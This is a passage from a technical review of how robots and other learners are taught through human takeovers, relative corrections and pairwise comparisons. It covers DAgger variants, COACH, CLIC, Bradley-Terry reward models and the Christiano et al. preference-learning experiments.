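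EIL assumes that an expert who does nothing is satisfied. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people supervising a robot arm often withheld necessary corrections when the robot performed poorly. EIL would count those uncorrected errors as good enough. Spencer and colleagues avoided this problem by training their driver to step in consistently. They also tested an inconsistent expert in a racing game, using a program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes. With this expert, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects this family of methods for ordinary drivers because such drivers can't be expected to intervene consistently.

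Stepping in more often doesn't always help. Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of a simulated expert, and a moderate level worked best. A very strict expert prevented mistakes the learner could have learned from, and a very lenient one gave the learner almost no examples.

### Who watches for trouble?

An expert who decides when to take over has to watch the whole time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot call for help instead. The robot calls when a situation is novel, which it detects when several policies trained on different samples of the data choose different actions. It also calls when a situation is familiar but risky, such as when a ring is wedged against the side of the cylinder it should slide over, and a network predicts a low chance of finishing the task. The person keeps control until the risk has fallen and the robot's choice of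 action is close to theirs.

In a simulated task with that ring and cylinder, the resulting policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, against 57 for HG-DAgger. But the person had also supplied about twice as many actions per successful training episode, so the timing of the calls may not explain the whole gain. With a surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs, the method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, only two more than HG-DAgger.

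The advantage was clearer when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. Participants had to watch all three robots with HG-DAgger, while with ThriftyDAgger they played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though participants took over less often with ThriftyDAgger (7.9 times compared with 10.6).

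A measure of novelty based on the robot's policy can need recalibrating each time the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead uses a separate model to decide when to call the expert. The model estimates from video and a written instruction how much of the task the robot has completed. The expert takes over and finishes the attempt if estimated progress falls sharply over the last 75 time steps, as when the robot drops a block, or stalls over the last 225, as when it keeps missing a grasp.

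At its best settings, this system had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it leaves alone.) The researchers then used one fixed setting on a real robot arm, with these success rates after two rounds of training:

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
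| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a rise of 15 percentage points means only three more successes. Across all four tasks, successes rose from 39 of 80 to 51 with Reward-DAgger and to 42 with ThriftyDAgger. These results are encouraging but far from precise.

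Reward-DAgger calls the expert only after something has visibly gone wrong, and a stalled attempt can last several seconds before the call. That delay is acceptable for a missed grasp but not for a car heading towards a wall. Calling people in also causes some of the same trouble as showing them snapshots, because someone who was looking at playing cards when the call came has not seen what the robot was doing and has to work out the situation before they can act well.

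### Saying only "more to the left"

The best-known method for learning from relative corrections is COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans). *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes a teacher who sends a signal h for each number in the action: 1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no correction. The program multiplies h by a step size e, which an engineer chooses in advance, and treats the result as the error in the learner's action. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents the neural-network version, in which the training label is the action taken plus this error.

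Suppose the drone turns right by 5 degrees where 20 would be correct, and the step size is 4 degrees. If the pilot signals "more", the new label is 9 degrees. The program updates the policy immediately, so the pilot can see whether the drone now turns further in similar situations and signal again if it still turns too little. The pilot doesn't need to know that 20 degrees is correct. MIND MELD instead requires the full angle and is designed to correct its size afterwards.

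COACH also learns to predict the teacher's signals and uses the prediction to scale its updates. If the teacher keeps signalling "more" in some situation, the prediction approaches 1 and the updates stay large. If "more" and "less" alternate, as they would near the right angle, the prediction stays close to 0 and the updates shrink.

This approach is flawed because the computer stores 9 degrees as the right answer, when it was only an improvement on 5. Once the drone has learned to turn by 18 degrees, training on the old label pulls it back towards 9. Such learners often have to discard all but the most recent corrections.

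Relative corrections can also give the learner too little information. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used them to guide a learner that also received rewards from its task. The learner needed roughly five to ten times fewer labels than it did with good-or-bad verdicts. But in a navigation task, 50 to 100 labels from demonstrations were enough, while relative corrections took 350 to 500. Programs gave the labels in these comparisons, so the figures measure how much each label helps the learner, not how hard it is for a person to give.

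### A set of acceptable actions

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) presents CLIC, a method that keeps old corrections useful by treating each one only as ruling out some actions. In the drone example, when the drone turns by 5 degrees and the pilot signals "more", the suggested turn is 9 degrees. The simplest form of the method accepts every turn closer to 9 than to 5, which means every turn above 7 degrees. If the drone later turns by 25 degrees and the pilot signals "less", the suggestion is 21 and the acceptable turns are those below 23. Together, the two corrections allow any turn between 7 and 23 degrees, so neither conflicts with a drone that has learned to turn by 18.

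When an action consists of several numbers, the set is a cone that opens in the direction the teacher indicated. The engineer chooses a wider cone for a less reliable teacher. If the teacher takes control and so gives a complete action, the set can instead be a ball around that action. Training then raises the probability that the policy picks an action in the set.

The method works only if the set still contains a good action. If the drone turns by 19 degrees when 20 is correct, and the pilot signals "more", a step of 4 degrees gives a suggestion of 23 and rules out everything below 21, including the correct turn. The step therefore has to be small compared with the smallest errors that people bother to correct.

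The researchers compared CLIC with methods that treat every correction as an exact target. These are average success rates over four simulated robot tasks, using the cone-shaped sets:

| What the teacher gave | CLIC | Diffusion policy with exact targets | Simpler policy with exact targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate actions | 95.4% | 96.0% | 77.6% (HG-DAgger) |
| Actions with random errors | 90.6% | 34.0% | 17.2% (HG-DAgger) |
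| Direction only | 93.3% | 1.5% | 39.3% (neural-network COACH) |

When the teacher's actions are accurate, sets work no better than a good diffusion policy. They help when the teacher's answers are wrong or incomplete, as people's usually are. The teacher here was a program, though, and in the last row the direction it gave was always right. Its errors in the middle row were random, whereas people's errors often follow a pattern. If a teacher consistently turns too far, the cone around each turn may be centred on the wrong turns.

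In the same test, one competing method used only the information that the teacher's action was better than the learner's. It averaged 6.6% even when the teacher's actions were accurate. Li and colleagues explain that such a comparison ranks only two actions, so a flexible policy can satisfy it and still choose badly. A simpler policy, which concentrates its choices around a single action, reached 83.6% with a rule that derives several comparisons from each correction.

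Human teachers took part in three tests with a real robot arm. In one, the arm had to catch a ball. The ball moved too fast for the teacher to demonstrate a catch with the available controls, but the teacher could still correct the arm's direction or the gripper's timing. By the end of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts. In another test, the arm had to pour from a bottle. The teacher took full control for roughly the first 15 episodes, when the policy had not yet learned the task, and then switched to relative corrections for the fine adjustments. The success rate reached 90% by episode 41. Neither test included a competing method.

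In the third test, the teacher gave complete actions to show the robot how to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. From the hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded in eight of ten attempts, while a diffusion policy trained on the same data succeeded in three.

### One takeover, several comparisons

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) combines takeovers with comparisons. The system shows the expert a simulated car and a line of dots that predicts where the car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing. If the dots run into another vehicle, the expert can take over before the car gets there. This gives the expert more time to react, but the car never reaches the dangerous states, so the recording contains no examples of what to do in them.

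The system fills this gap with the predicted states. Suppose the car is driving straight towards a parked vehicle and the expert steers left. The system stores the expert's steering as a demonstration for the current state. For each of the next four predicted states, it also stores a comparison that ranks steering left above driving straight. The expert was never asked about those states, so the comparisons rest on the assumption that the same correction would still be an improvement a moment later.

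After 10,000 steps of training with a human expert, who was in control for about 2,900 of them, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives. With the same number of steps, the success rate was 45% for ThriftyDAgger and 1% for EIL, although the expert had been in control for 6,900 steps with EIL. The human driver succeeded in 95% of drives. EIL had done well on the small car, but that problem was much narrower, with a single corner and 64 possible manoeuvres.

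Further tests with a program as the expert separated the parts of the method:

| What the learner trained on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The expert's actions in the states where the expert acted | 42% |
| The expert's action copied into the predicted states as the right answer | 36% |
| The comparisons alone | 4% |
| The expert's actions and the comparisons | 81% |

The second row is worse than the first, probably because a car closer to the obstacle needs a sharper turn than the one the expert made. The comparison is still correct for that car, since even a turn that is too gentle is better than none. So a comparison can stay correct when a change of situation makes an exact label wrong. The third row shows that comparisons were of little use without some demonstrated actions.

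Success was highest when the system extended each correction over four predicted states. It fell when the system went much further, because the expert's original action no longer suited the situation. The method assumes that the expert knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, and Cai and colleagues have tested it only in simulation.

### What the expert still has to do

These methods remove different parts of the difficulty:

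| Approach | Does the expert feel the effect of an action? | Must the expert know its exact size? | Does the expert know what came before? | What the expert still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over at will | Yes | No, they can adjust as they go | Yes, from watching | Constant attention, quick reactions and the skill to recover |
| Taking over when called | Yes | No, they can adjust as they go | Often not | Time to grasp the situation and the skill to recover |
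| Relative correction | Only through the learner's later behaviour | No | Yes, from watching | The right direction, given promptly |
| Taking over with a forecast | Yes | No, they can adjust as they go | Yes, from watching | Attention, a reliable forecast and the skill to recover |

Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable if the expert can't recognise danger and react quickly. Relative corrections can also arrive late, like the drone pilot's labels, so the computer may attach them to the wrong moment.

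People's actions aren't reliable when they take control either. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots over about 2,000 trajectories. The researchers estimated the value of each human correction and of the robot's own action at that moment, assuming ideal behaviour afterwards. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. The takeovers can still be useful, because the robot would not have behaved ideally afterwards, and a person may rescue an attempt with a series of mediocre actions. But a learner that copies each correction as the right answer will copy many actions that were no better than its own.

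People also differ in how much they intervene. In *I3L* (2026), three operators corrected a robot that was learning to hang up a mug. In the first round, one operator was in control 34.6% of the time and the other two about 16% each. Over three rounds, the cumulative shares fell to 19.9%, 14.7% and 11.8%. This suggests the robot improved under all three, although the operators may also have become more tolerant.

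Every form of taking over requires someone who can steer the machine out of trouble. Relative corrections require less of the teacher, as the ball-catching robot shows, but the teacher must still know which way each part of the action should change. A person may see at once that a robot hand with ten joints has the wrong grip, but not know which joint should bend further.

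## Is comparing easier than naming?

An expert asked to name an action has to come up with it, but one asked to compare two actions only has to recognise the better one. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) give the analogy of a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Warnell and colleagues, in which programs trained on people's judgements played a video game better than their trainers did.

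### Recognising without producing

Suppose a drone is heading for a tree, and the pilot has to choose between a 5-degree turn and a 20-degree turn. The pilot doesn't have to think of the 20-degree turn, set it on a joystick or explain why it is better. If the pilot watches two recorded flights instead of looking at two turns drawn on a still picture, the pilot doesn't have to predict the outcome either, because one drone visibly hits the tree. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider comparing whole stretches of behaviour much less demanding than comparing single actions, though they warn that watching two recordings may take more time or thought.

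Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, add that a person's choices show what they want, which may differ from what they do in a demonstration. They cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves.

Comparing can require knowledge that naming does not. A pilot who knows that a 20-degree turn is right can rank it above any other, but may not know whether 10 or 35 degrees would be the smaller mistake. Replacing one named action can also take many comparisons. Klein and colleagues' chess positions had an average of 31 legal moves, and finding the best of 31 moves by comparing two at a time takes at least 30 comparisons.

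"Easier" can mean that comparing takes less effort, gives more consistent answers, or gives correct answers more often. A pilot who always picks the sharper of two turns will answer quickly and consistently, but will be wrong whenever the gentler turn is better. So evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Telling two magnitudes apart

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to turn people's choices between pairs of things into positions on a scale, even for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. But the law is a method of measurement and doesn't imply that people are better at comparing than at rating.

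Most of the evidence that comparing is easier than naming comes from a task called absolute identification. People learn a number for each of several stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as tones of different loudness. They then hear one tone at a time and have to give its number. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) note that people are surprisingly bad at this, considering how well they can tell the same stimuli apart. They propose that people judge how the current stimulus differs from the previous one and work out its number from that, without storing absolute magnitudes in memory. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps louder, they answer "6".

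Critics dispute this explanation. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence against it. Other critics found that people become more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and argued that the model could predict this only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to data from individual trials, although it underestimates how large the improvement is. The dispute is about how people identify a magnitude and doesn't cast doubt on the finding that they do it poorly.

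A pilot who labels a frame with a joystick faces a similar problem, because they have to place a turn on a scale without another turn to compare it with. The research on tones therefore gives some reason to expect comparisons to help with joystick angles. It has little bearing on chess moves, which people can name without using a scale. Even for the pilot, it supports only part of the argument. To see which of two turns is sharper, the pilot only has to compare their sizes, but to know which is better, they must also judge how sharp a turn is needed to avoid the tree.

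### The same order, different cut-offs

Some experts disagree because they use different cut-offs. Doctors check premature babies for plus disease, an abnormal change in the retina's blood vessels that helps them decide whether to treat. *SmartPlus*, which presents a computer program for grading these changes, attributes the wide variation in diagnoses mainly to specialists' different cut-offs between levels of abnormality.

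Doctors who disagree about diagnoses may still agree about which of two eyes is worse. Suppose two doctors would rank five eyes in the same order of severity, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst two and the other in the worst four. They disagree about two of the five diagnoses, but would give the same answer for all ten pairs. They agree more on the comparisons because comparing two eyes doesn't require a cut-off, though a doctor still needs one to decide whether to treat a baby.

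Comparisons leave out something that scores include, but they may still give better estimates. The argument that they can't starts from the fact that a computer can always turn scores into comparisons by checking which is higher. It then applies the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data can't add information about the thing being measured. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this argument assumes that a comparison calculated from two scores contains the same kind of error as one a person makes directly.

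Experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, contradicted this assumption. In one, described in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), workers either chose the better of two taglines or rated each from 0 to 10. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that, across a variety of tasks, individual scores were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons.

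Suppose one tagline is 10 points better than another on a 100-point scale, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The better tagline then gets the higher score only about 68% of the time. If people who see both taglines together choose the better one 80% of the time, comparing them directly is more accurate than comparing their scores. When the researchers fitted statistical models to their data, comparisons gave more accurate estimates than scores only when the noise in the comparisons was low enough.

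In both conditions, the workers judged existing taglines and did not have to write better ones. Research on scoring and comparing therefore provides little evidence about how recognising a good option differs from producing one.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Some education researchers want judges to compare pupils' work instead of marking it. Each judge sees two pieces of work, picks the better one, then does the same with many other pairs. A statistical model uses all the judges' choices to place each piece on a scale. Advocates often justify this method by saying people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time.

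Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, object that advocates cite little evidence for this beyond Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming, whose work gives limited support. Thurstone had people compare things they could take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting samples. An essay takes minutes to read, so a judge may have to compare the second essay with a memory of the first, or fall back on an internal standard. Someone who watches two long robot recordings one after the other could have the same problem. Laming wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but he also called them "little better than ordinal" and argued that exams should stick to questions with objective answers.

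Comparisons of pupils' work tend to be reliable. Across 16 exercises, a measure of reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, which is higher than is typical for marked essays. One reason is that a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which essay is better, much as eye doctors with different cut-offs can agree on which eye is worse. Another is that judges look at each piece of work many times, whereas usually only one or two people mark it. Averaging would make marks more reliable too. If a single mark had a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula would give 0.94 for the average of ten independent marks. Some research also suggests that the measure used for comparisons is inflated.

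The same problem affects claims about effort. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs cite a study in which judges took 33 seconds to compare two science reports and 51 seconds to mark one. In another, the faster half of the comparisons of primary-school writing took an average of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, against an estimated 15 to 20 minutes to mark one script. A single comparison is quicker in both cases, but each piece of work has to appear in several. If each appears in ten, judges make five comparisons per piece, because each comparison covers two. Comparing then takes 2 minutes and 45 seconds per science report, about three times as long as marking, and about 16 minutes per primary-school script, which saves little or no time.

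Asking people for a comparison also doesn't guarantee that they will make one directly. Some judges could compare two scripts only by marking each in the traditional way, even after being told not to, according to Research Matters (2022), a journal published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment.

Whether the results are correct is a separate question. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, agree with Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs that it needs testing, and review their own group's research. Scores based on comparisons generally correlated with pupils' grades and with conventional marks. But judges evidently still need expertise to recognise the better of two answers, even with both in front of them. When postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared mathematical work, their judgements were unreliable, and the resulting scores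 correlated only modestly with those from research mathematicians.

In another of the group's studies, comparisons of primary-school mathematics reflected pupils' writing skills as well as their numeracy. Judges can therefore agree with one another while partly rewarding the wrong thing. Thurstone's method has the same limitation. He later stressed in *The Measurement of Value* that it needs no physical measurement and still "provides formal checks of internal consistency". But a judge who always prefers the neater page would pass these checks, because they only detect inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

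### How much effort do comparisons save robot teachers?

Merker, Walker and Bobu (*Asking Smarter Questions*, 2026) measured effort with a standard questionnaire in which people rate their workload from 0 to 100 on six scales, including physical demand, mental demand and frustration. Twelve people watched pairs of simulated movements by a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee and chose the better one. The researchers compared their workload ratings with those of 12 other people who, in an earlier study, had taught a robot by moving its arm by hand.

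| Average rating | Comparing movements | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| All six scales | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| The five scales other than physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand is statistically significant, and it accounts for about two thirds of the gap in the overall average. The small difference on the other five scales gives little support to the idea that comparing takes much less thought. It doesn't prove that the two methods are equally tiring mentally, because groups of 12 could easily miss a moderate difference.

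The ratings in the table come from comparisons made with advice on what to look at. For example, a message told people that the robot was uncertain about how to handle the distance to a laptop and asked them to focus on that. The same 12 people also made comparisons without advice, and their overall workload was about 25, slightly higher than for guiding the arm. Those who guided the arm had also received explanations, so the two workloads aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that much of the apparent reduction in workload came from the advice.

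With the advice, the robot also learned more from ten comparisons, and people found the questions easier to answer and understand. Better answers may not be the only reason the robot learned more, because the program also treated people's answers as if they had considered only the feature mentioned in the advice. Some participants felt constrained by this, and one was unsure how much priority to give that feature over the others. In simulations where the robot was uncertain about only one feature, learning with advice peaked early and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest.

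In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of imaginary mushrooms to three groups of 12 people. The first group only chose the better mushroom in each pair. The second also compared features such as colour and smell, and the third did both and described in words which features mattered. A program learned most from the third group, which did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the first. So there may be little reason to leave out descriptions just because comparisons don't require them. However, the researchers had told participants how to calculate each mushroom's value, which made their reasons easier to state than a pilot's would be, since a pilot has no such formula for a good turn.

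Palan and colleagues tested whether comparisons led to a better robot. Fifteen people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. They used two systems:

- With the first, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard.
- With the second, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 comparisons.

The researchers chose these numbers so that both systems would learn roughly equally well from a simulated teacher. In effect, 15 comparisons replaced four demonstrations, or nearly four for each. Comparing therefore saves effort only if making nearly four comparisons is easier than giving one demonstration.

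Participants thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred to use that system in future. Both results were statistically significant. But they did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use, even though many had struggled to steer the arm. One reason was that the computer needed about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, which added up to more than 11 minutes of waiting. One participant also found it hard to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons.

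Part of the difference in results came from a weakness in the demonstration-only system. It sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding the block that the robot didn't reach for the goal when the block was closer than in training. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training scenes and better-chosen features would solve this. Because DemPref also used a demonstration, the study doesn't show how well comparisons alone would have worked.

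Both robot studies compared choosing with demonstrating a movement. Someone who guides or steers a robot arm can see or feel it respond, whereas DAgger requires the expert to name an action without controlling the robot.

### When naming was more accurate

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that people asked to name actions were more accurate than people asked to judge actions. The task was Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it must roll back and forth to gain speed. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving, which gave the researchers a correct answer for nearly every situation.

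Twenty students who were new to machine learning took part. Ten could press a key at each step to tell the car to accelerate left or right. The other ten could approve or disapprove of the car's last action. By default, they had half a second to respond, and they could also do nothing.

The people who named actions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged them, and they gave advice at almost twice the rate per opportunity. They were also more confident in their advice. On average, 66% of the verdicts from those who judged were positive. The better results from naming are surprising because Bignold and colleagues had described verdicts as requiring less effort than recommendations.

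The task suited naming unusually well because it met most of the conditions under which people can name a good action. There were only two possible answers, and the researchers had explained the solution beforehand, so people could follow a simple rule and didn't need any skill that was hard to put into words.

Delay also affected the two groups differently, which Bignold and colleagues suggest as the main explanation. Imagine that the car should accelerate right for 20 steps and then left for 20, and that two people know this but their answers arrive one step late. The person who names the direction is wrong only when it changes, once in 20 steps, so their accuracy is 95%. The other person judges the car's last action. If the untrained car chooses left or right at random, it has made a new choice by the time the verdict arrives, so the verdict is correct only half the time. The data fit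 this explanation, because people who named actions made most of their mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

A yes-or-no verdict on one action is also not a comparison, because the person sees no alternative. The people who told the car to go left or right were making an action comparison, since they chose the better of two actions in the current state. The experiment is good evidence against rapid verdicts on single actions, but much weaker evidence against comparisons. Someone who compares two recordings doesn't have to keep up with a moving car. Merker and colleagues' participants, for instance, could replay both movements as often as they liked.

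A direct test would need more than two actions, no time pressure, and the same people naming and comparing in the same states. The relabelling test with the robot arm could have included one by also showing the five participants the video with two commands drawn on it, one their own and one altered, and asking them to pick the one they had given. If they had usually picked their own, their poor labels would have come largely from difficulty producing a command. If they had done no better than chance, choosing between commands would not have helped them either.

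## How does a machine learn what to do from comparisons?

A pilot who prefers one flight to another has not said how far the drone should turn. The learner has to work that out, usually in two stages. A computer first uses the expert's choices to give behaviour numerical scores, and the learner then practises until its own behaviour scores well.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score, and that an option wins more often the further its score is ahead. If two segments have scores R₁ and R₂, the probability that the expert prefers the first is

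P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

With scores of 3 and 1, this gives 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

A reward model scores each step of a segment, and the segment's score is the sum of its step scores. Training adjusts the model to make the expert's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model scores two segments 3 and 1. If the expert picks the first, the penalty is 0.13. If the expert picks the second, the penalty is 2.13, and training lowers the first score and raises the second.

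Although the expert judges whole clips, the fitted model can score single moments. If clips in which the drone skims past a trunk usually lose, the model can predict this by giving low scores to moments close to a trunk. But if the drone also wobbles every time it gets close, the answers don't show whether the pilot dislikes the closeness or the wobble. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off, because longer clips give people more context but make it harder to tell which steps deserve the credit.

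### Practising for a higher score

The learner then uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The reward model supplies the rewards. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The learner's current policy controls the machine and produces new trajectories.
2. A computer picks pairs of segments from them, and the expert says which of each pair is better.
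3. The computer refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. The learner practises, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.
5. The cycle starts again with the changed policy.

The drone learns how far to turn without anyone ever naming an action. It tries turns of different sizes and keeps those that lead to high scores. The reward model scores these attempts, so the pilot doesn't have to watch most of them.

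All this practice is easy in a simulator but slow and risky with a real machine. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) rejects PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for real robots because PPO needs too many trials. The paper proposes algorithms that can also learn from older recordings.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Two research groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, but the early systems handled only small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used neural networks to scale the approach up to video games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They wanted a way to teach tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

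Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

The program usually trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs this way made learning worse in some tasks. The calculation also included a 10% chance that a person answered at random, so that a single careless answer would distort the scores less. The probability that a person prefers an option scored 3 to one scored 1 then falls from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84, and it cannot exceed 0.95, however large the difference in scores.

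The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, the learner improved substantially in most games with 5,500 comparisons, though often less than it did with the true reward. In Enduro, a racing game, people's answers worked better than the game's own points. The game gives points for overtaking cars, which a learner seldom does by chance, but people also gave credit for getting closer to a car. In Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

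The backflip task had no existing reward. The simulated robot, Hopper, is a single leg, so people cannot demonstrate the movement with their own bodies, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good flip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

The experiments show that people can teach behaviour such as backflips and one-legged running through comparisons, but not how reliably someone outside the research team would succeed. The researchers themselves judged those two behaviours, and each result with human answers on the benchmark tasks came from a single training run.

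Christiano and colleagues also tested asking all the questions at the start of training. In Pong, the learner sometimes came to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early behaviour, and its scores were unreliable in the new situations that the improving policy reached. Behavioural cloning fails for a similar reason. The remedy is also similar to DAgger's, since the expert has to keep judging the learner's current behaviour.

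### Why clips worked better than single frames

In the robot tasks, the learner did much worse with the same number of comparisons when single frames replaced clips, because each answer gave it information about only two moments instead of two stretches of behaviour. This result does not show that human judgement needs temporal context, since the questions were answered by a program with access to the true reward, which could judge a single frame perfectly well.

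The researchers give no figures, but they noticed that raters needed some time just to understand what was going on, so shortening an already short clip saved little effort. Above a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. A longer clip was more useful than a shorter one, though less useful per frame. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context.

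### Ranking the actions in one state

An action comparison asks about a single decision, so the learner doesn't have to work out which moment in a clip made the difference. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, use the example of chess, where commentators mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. The symbols rank moves without putting a number on the difference. Commentators use separate symbols for positions, because an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat and still leave a bad position. A comparison of two moves should therefore depend on what else the player could have done, not on how good the position looks afterwards.

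The learner ranks all the actions in a state instead of predicting only the best one. It trains a small model for each pair of actions (ten models for five actions) and combines their votes into a ranking. This helps when two actions tie. If a tree ahead has equal gaps on both sides, a ranking method can still learn that going left and going right are both better than flying straight on, while a method that needs a single best action learns nothing from that state.

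A computer, not a person, answered these questions. It started a simulation from the same state twice, tried a different action each time, followed the current policy afterwards and compared the results. This is rarely possible with a physical robot. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that actions in the real world are often irreversible, which makes it hard to collect a good and a bad action from the same situation. An expert can judge two proposed actions before the robot tries either, but then has to predict the results of each.

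### Asking only when plausible models disagree

The algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues relies on predictions of this kind. It assumes that the expert tends to prefer the action with the higher Q-value under the expert's own policy, πₑ. In other words, the expert considers how things would go if the learner took each action once and the expert then took over. The expert can make mistakes, and prefers action a to action b in state x with probability

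P = φ(Q^πₑ(x, a) − Q^πₑ(x, b))

where φ can be the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It keeps every model of the expert's preferences that fits the earlier answers well enough.
2. It works out which action each of these models considers best.
3. If they all agree, it takes that action without asking.
4. If they don't, it shows the expert two of the candidate actions, records the answer and takes one of the two at random.

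The models may still differ on how much better one action is than another. The learner doesn't query this difference, because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

Sekhari and colleagues prove two bounds for T episodes of H steps each. Regret is the total reward by which the learner falls short of the expert:

Regret ≤ Õ(H × min{√(ATβ), A²β²d/Δ}) − Adv

Questions ≤ Õ(H × min{T, A³β³d²/Δ²})

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions, and β reflects how hard it is to fit the models to the answers. Δ is the smallest gap in Q-value between the best action and any other. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly how many answers the learner can fail to predict before it can predict the rest. Adv measures how much the expert's policy could be improved.

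In the worst case, regret grows with the square root of T, the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, regret is only ten times as large, so the average shortfall per episode falls to a tenth. If one action is always clearly best, regret and the number of questions both nearly stop growing. Close decisions can require many more questions, because halving Δ quadruples the bound on questions even if d stays the same.

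These bounds don't guarantee that the number of questions will be small enough for a person to answer. With five actions, d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the expression A³d²/Δ² is 1.25 million for each step of the task, before including β and the hidden factors. The number needed in practice may be much lower, but Sekhari and colleagues left practical implementations to future work.

### How the learner can surpass the expert

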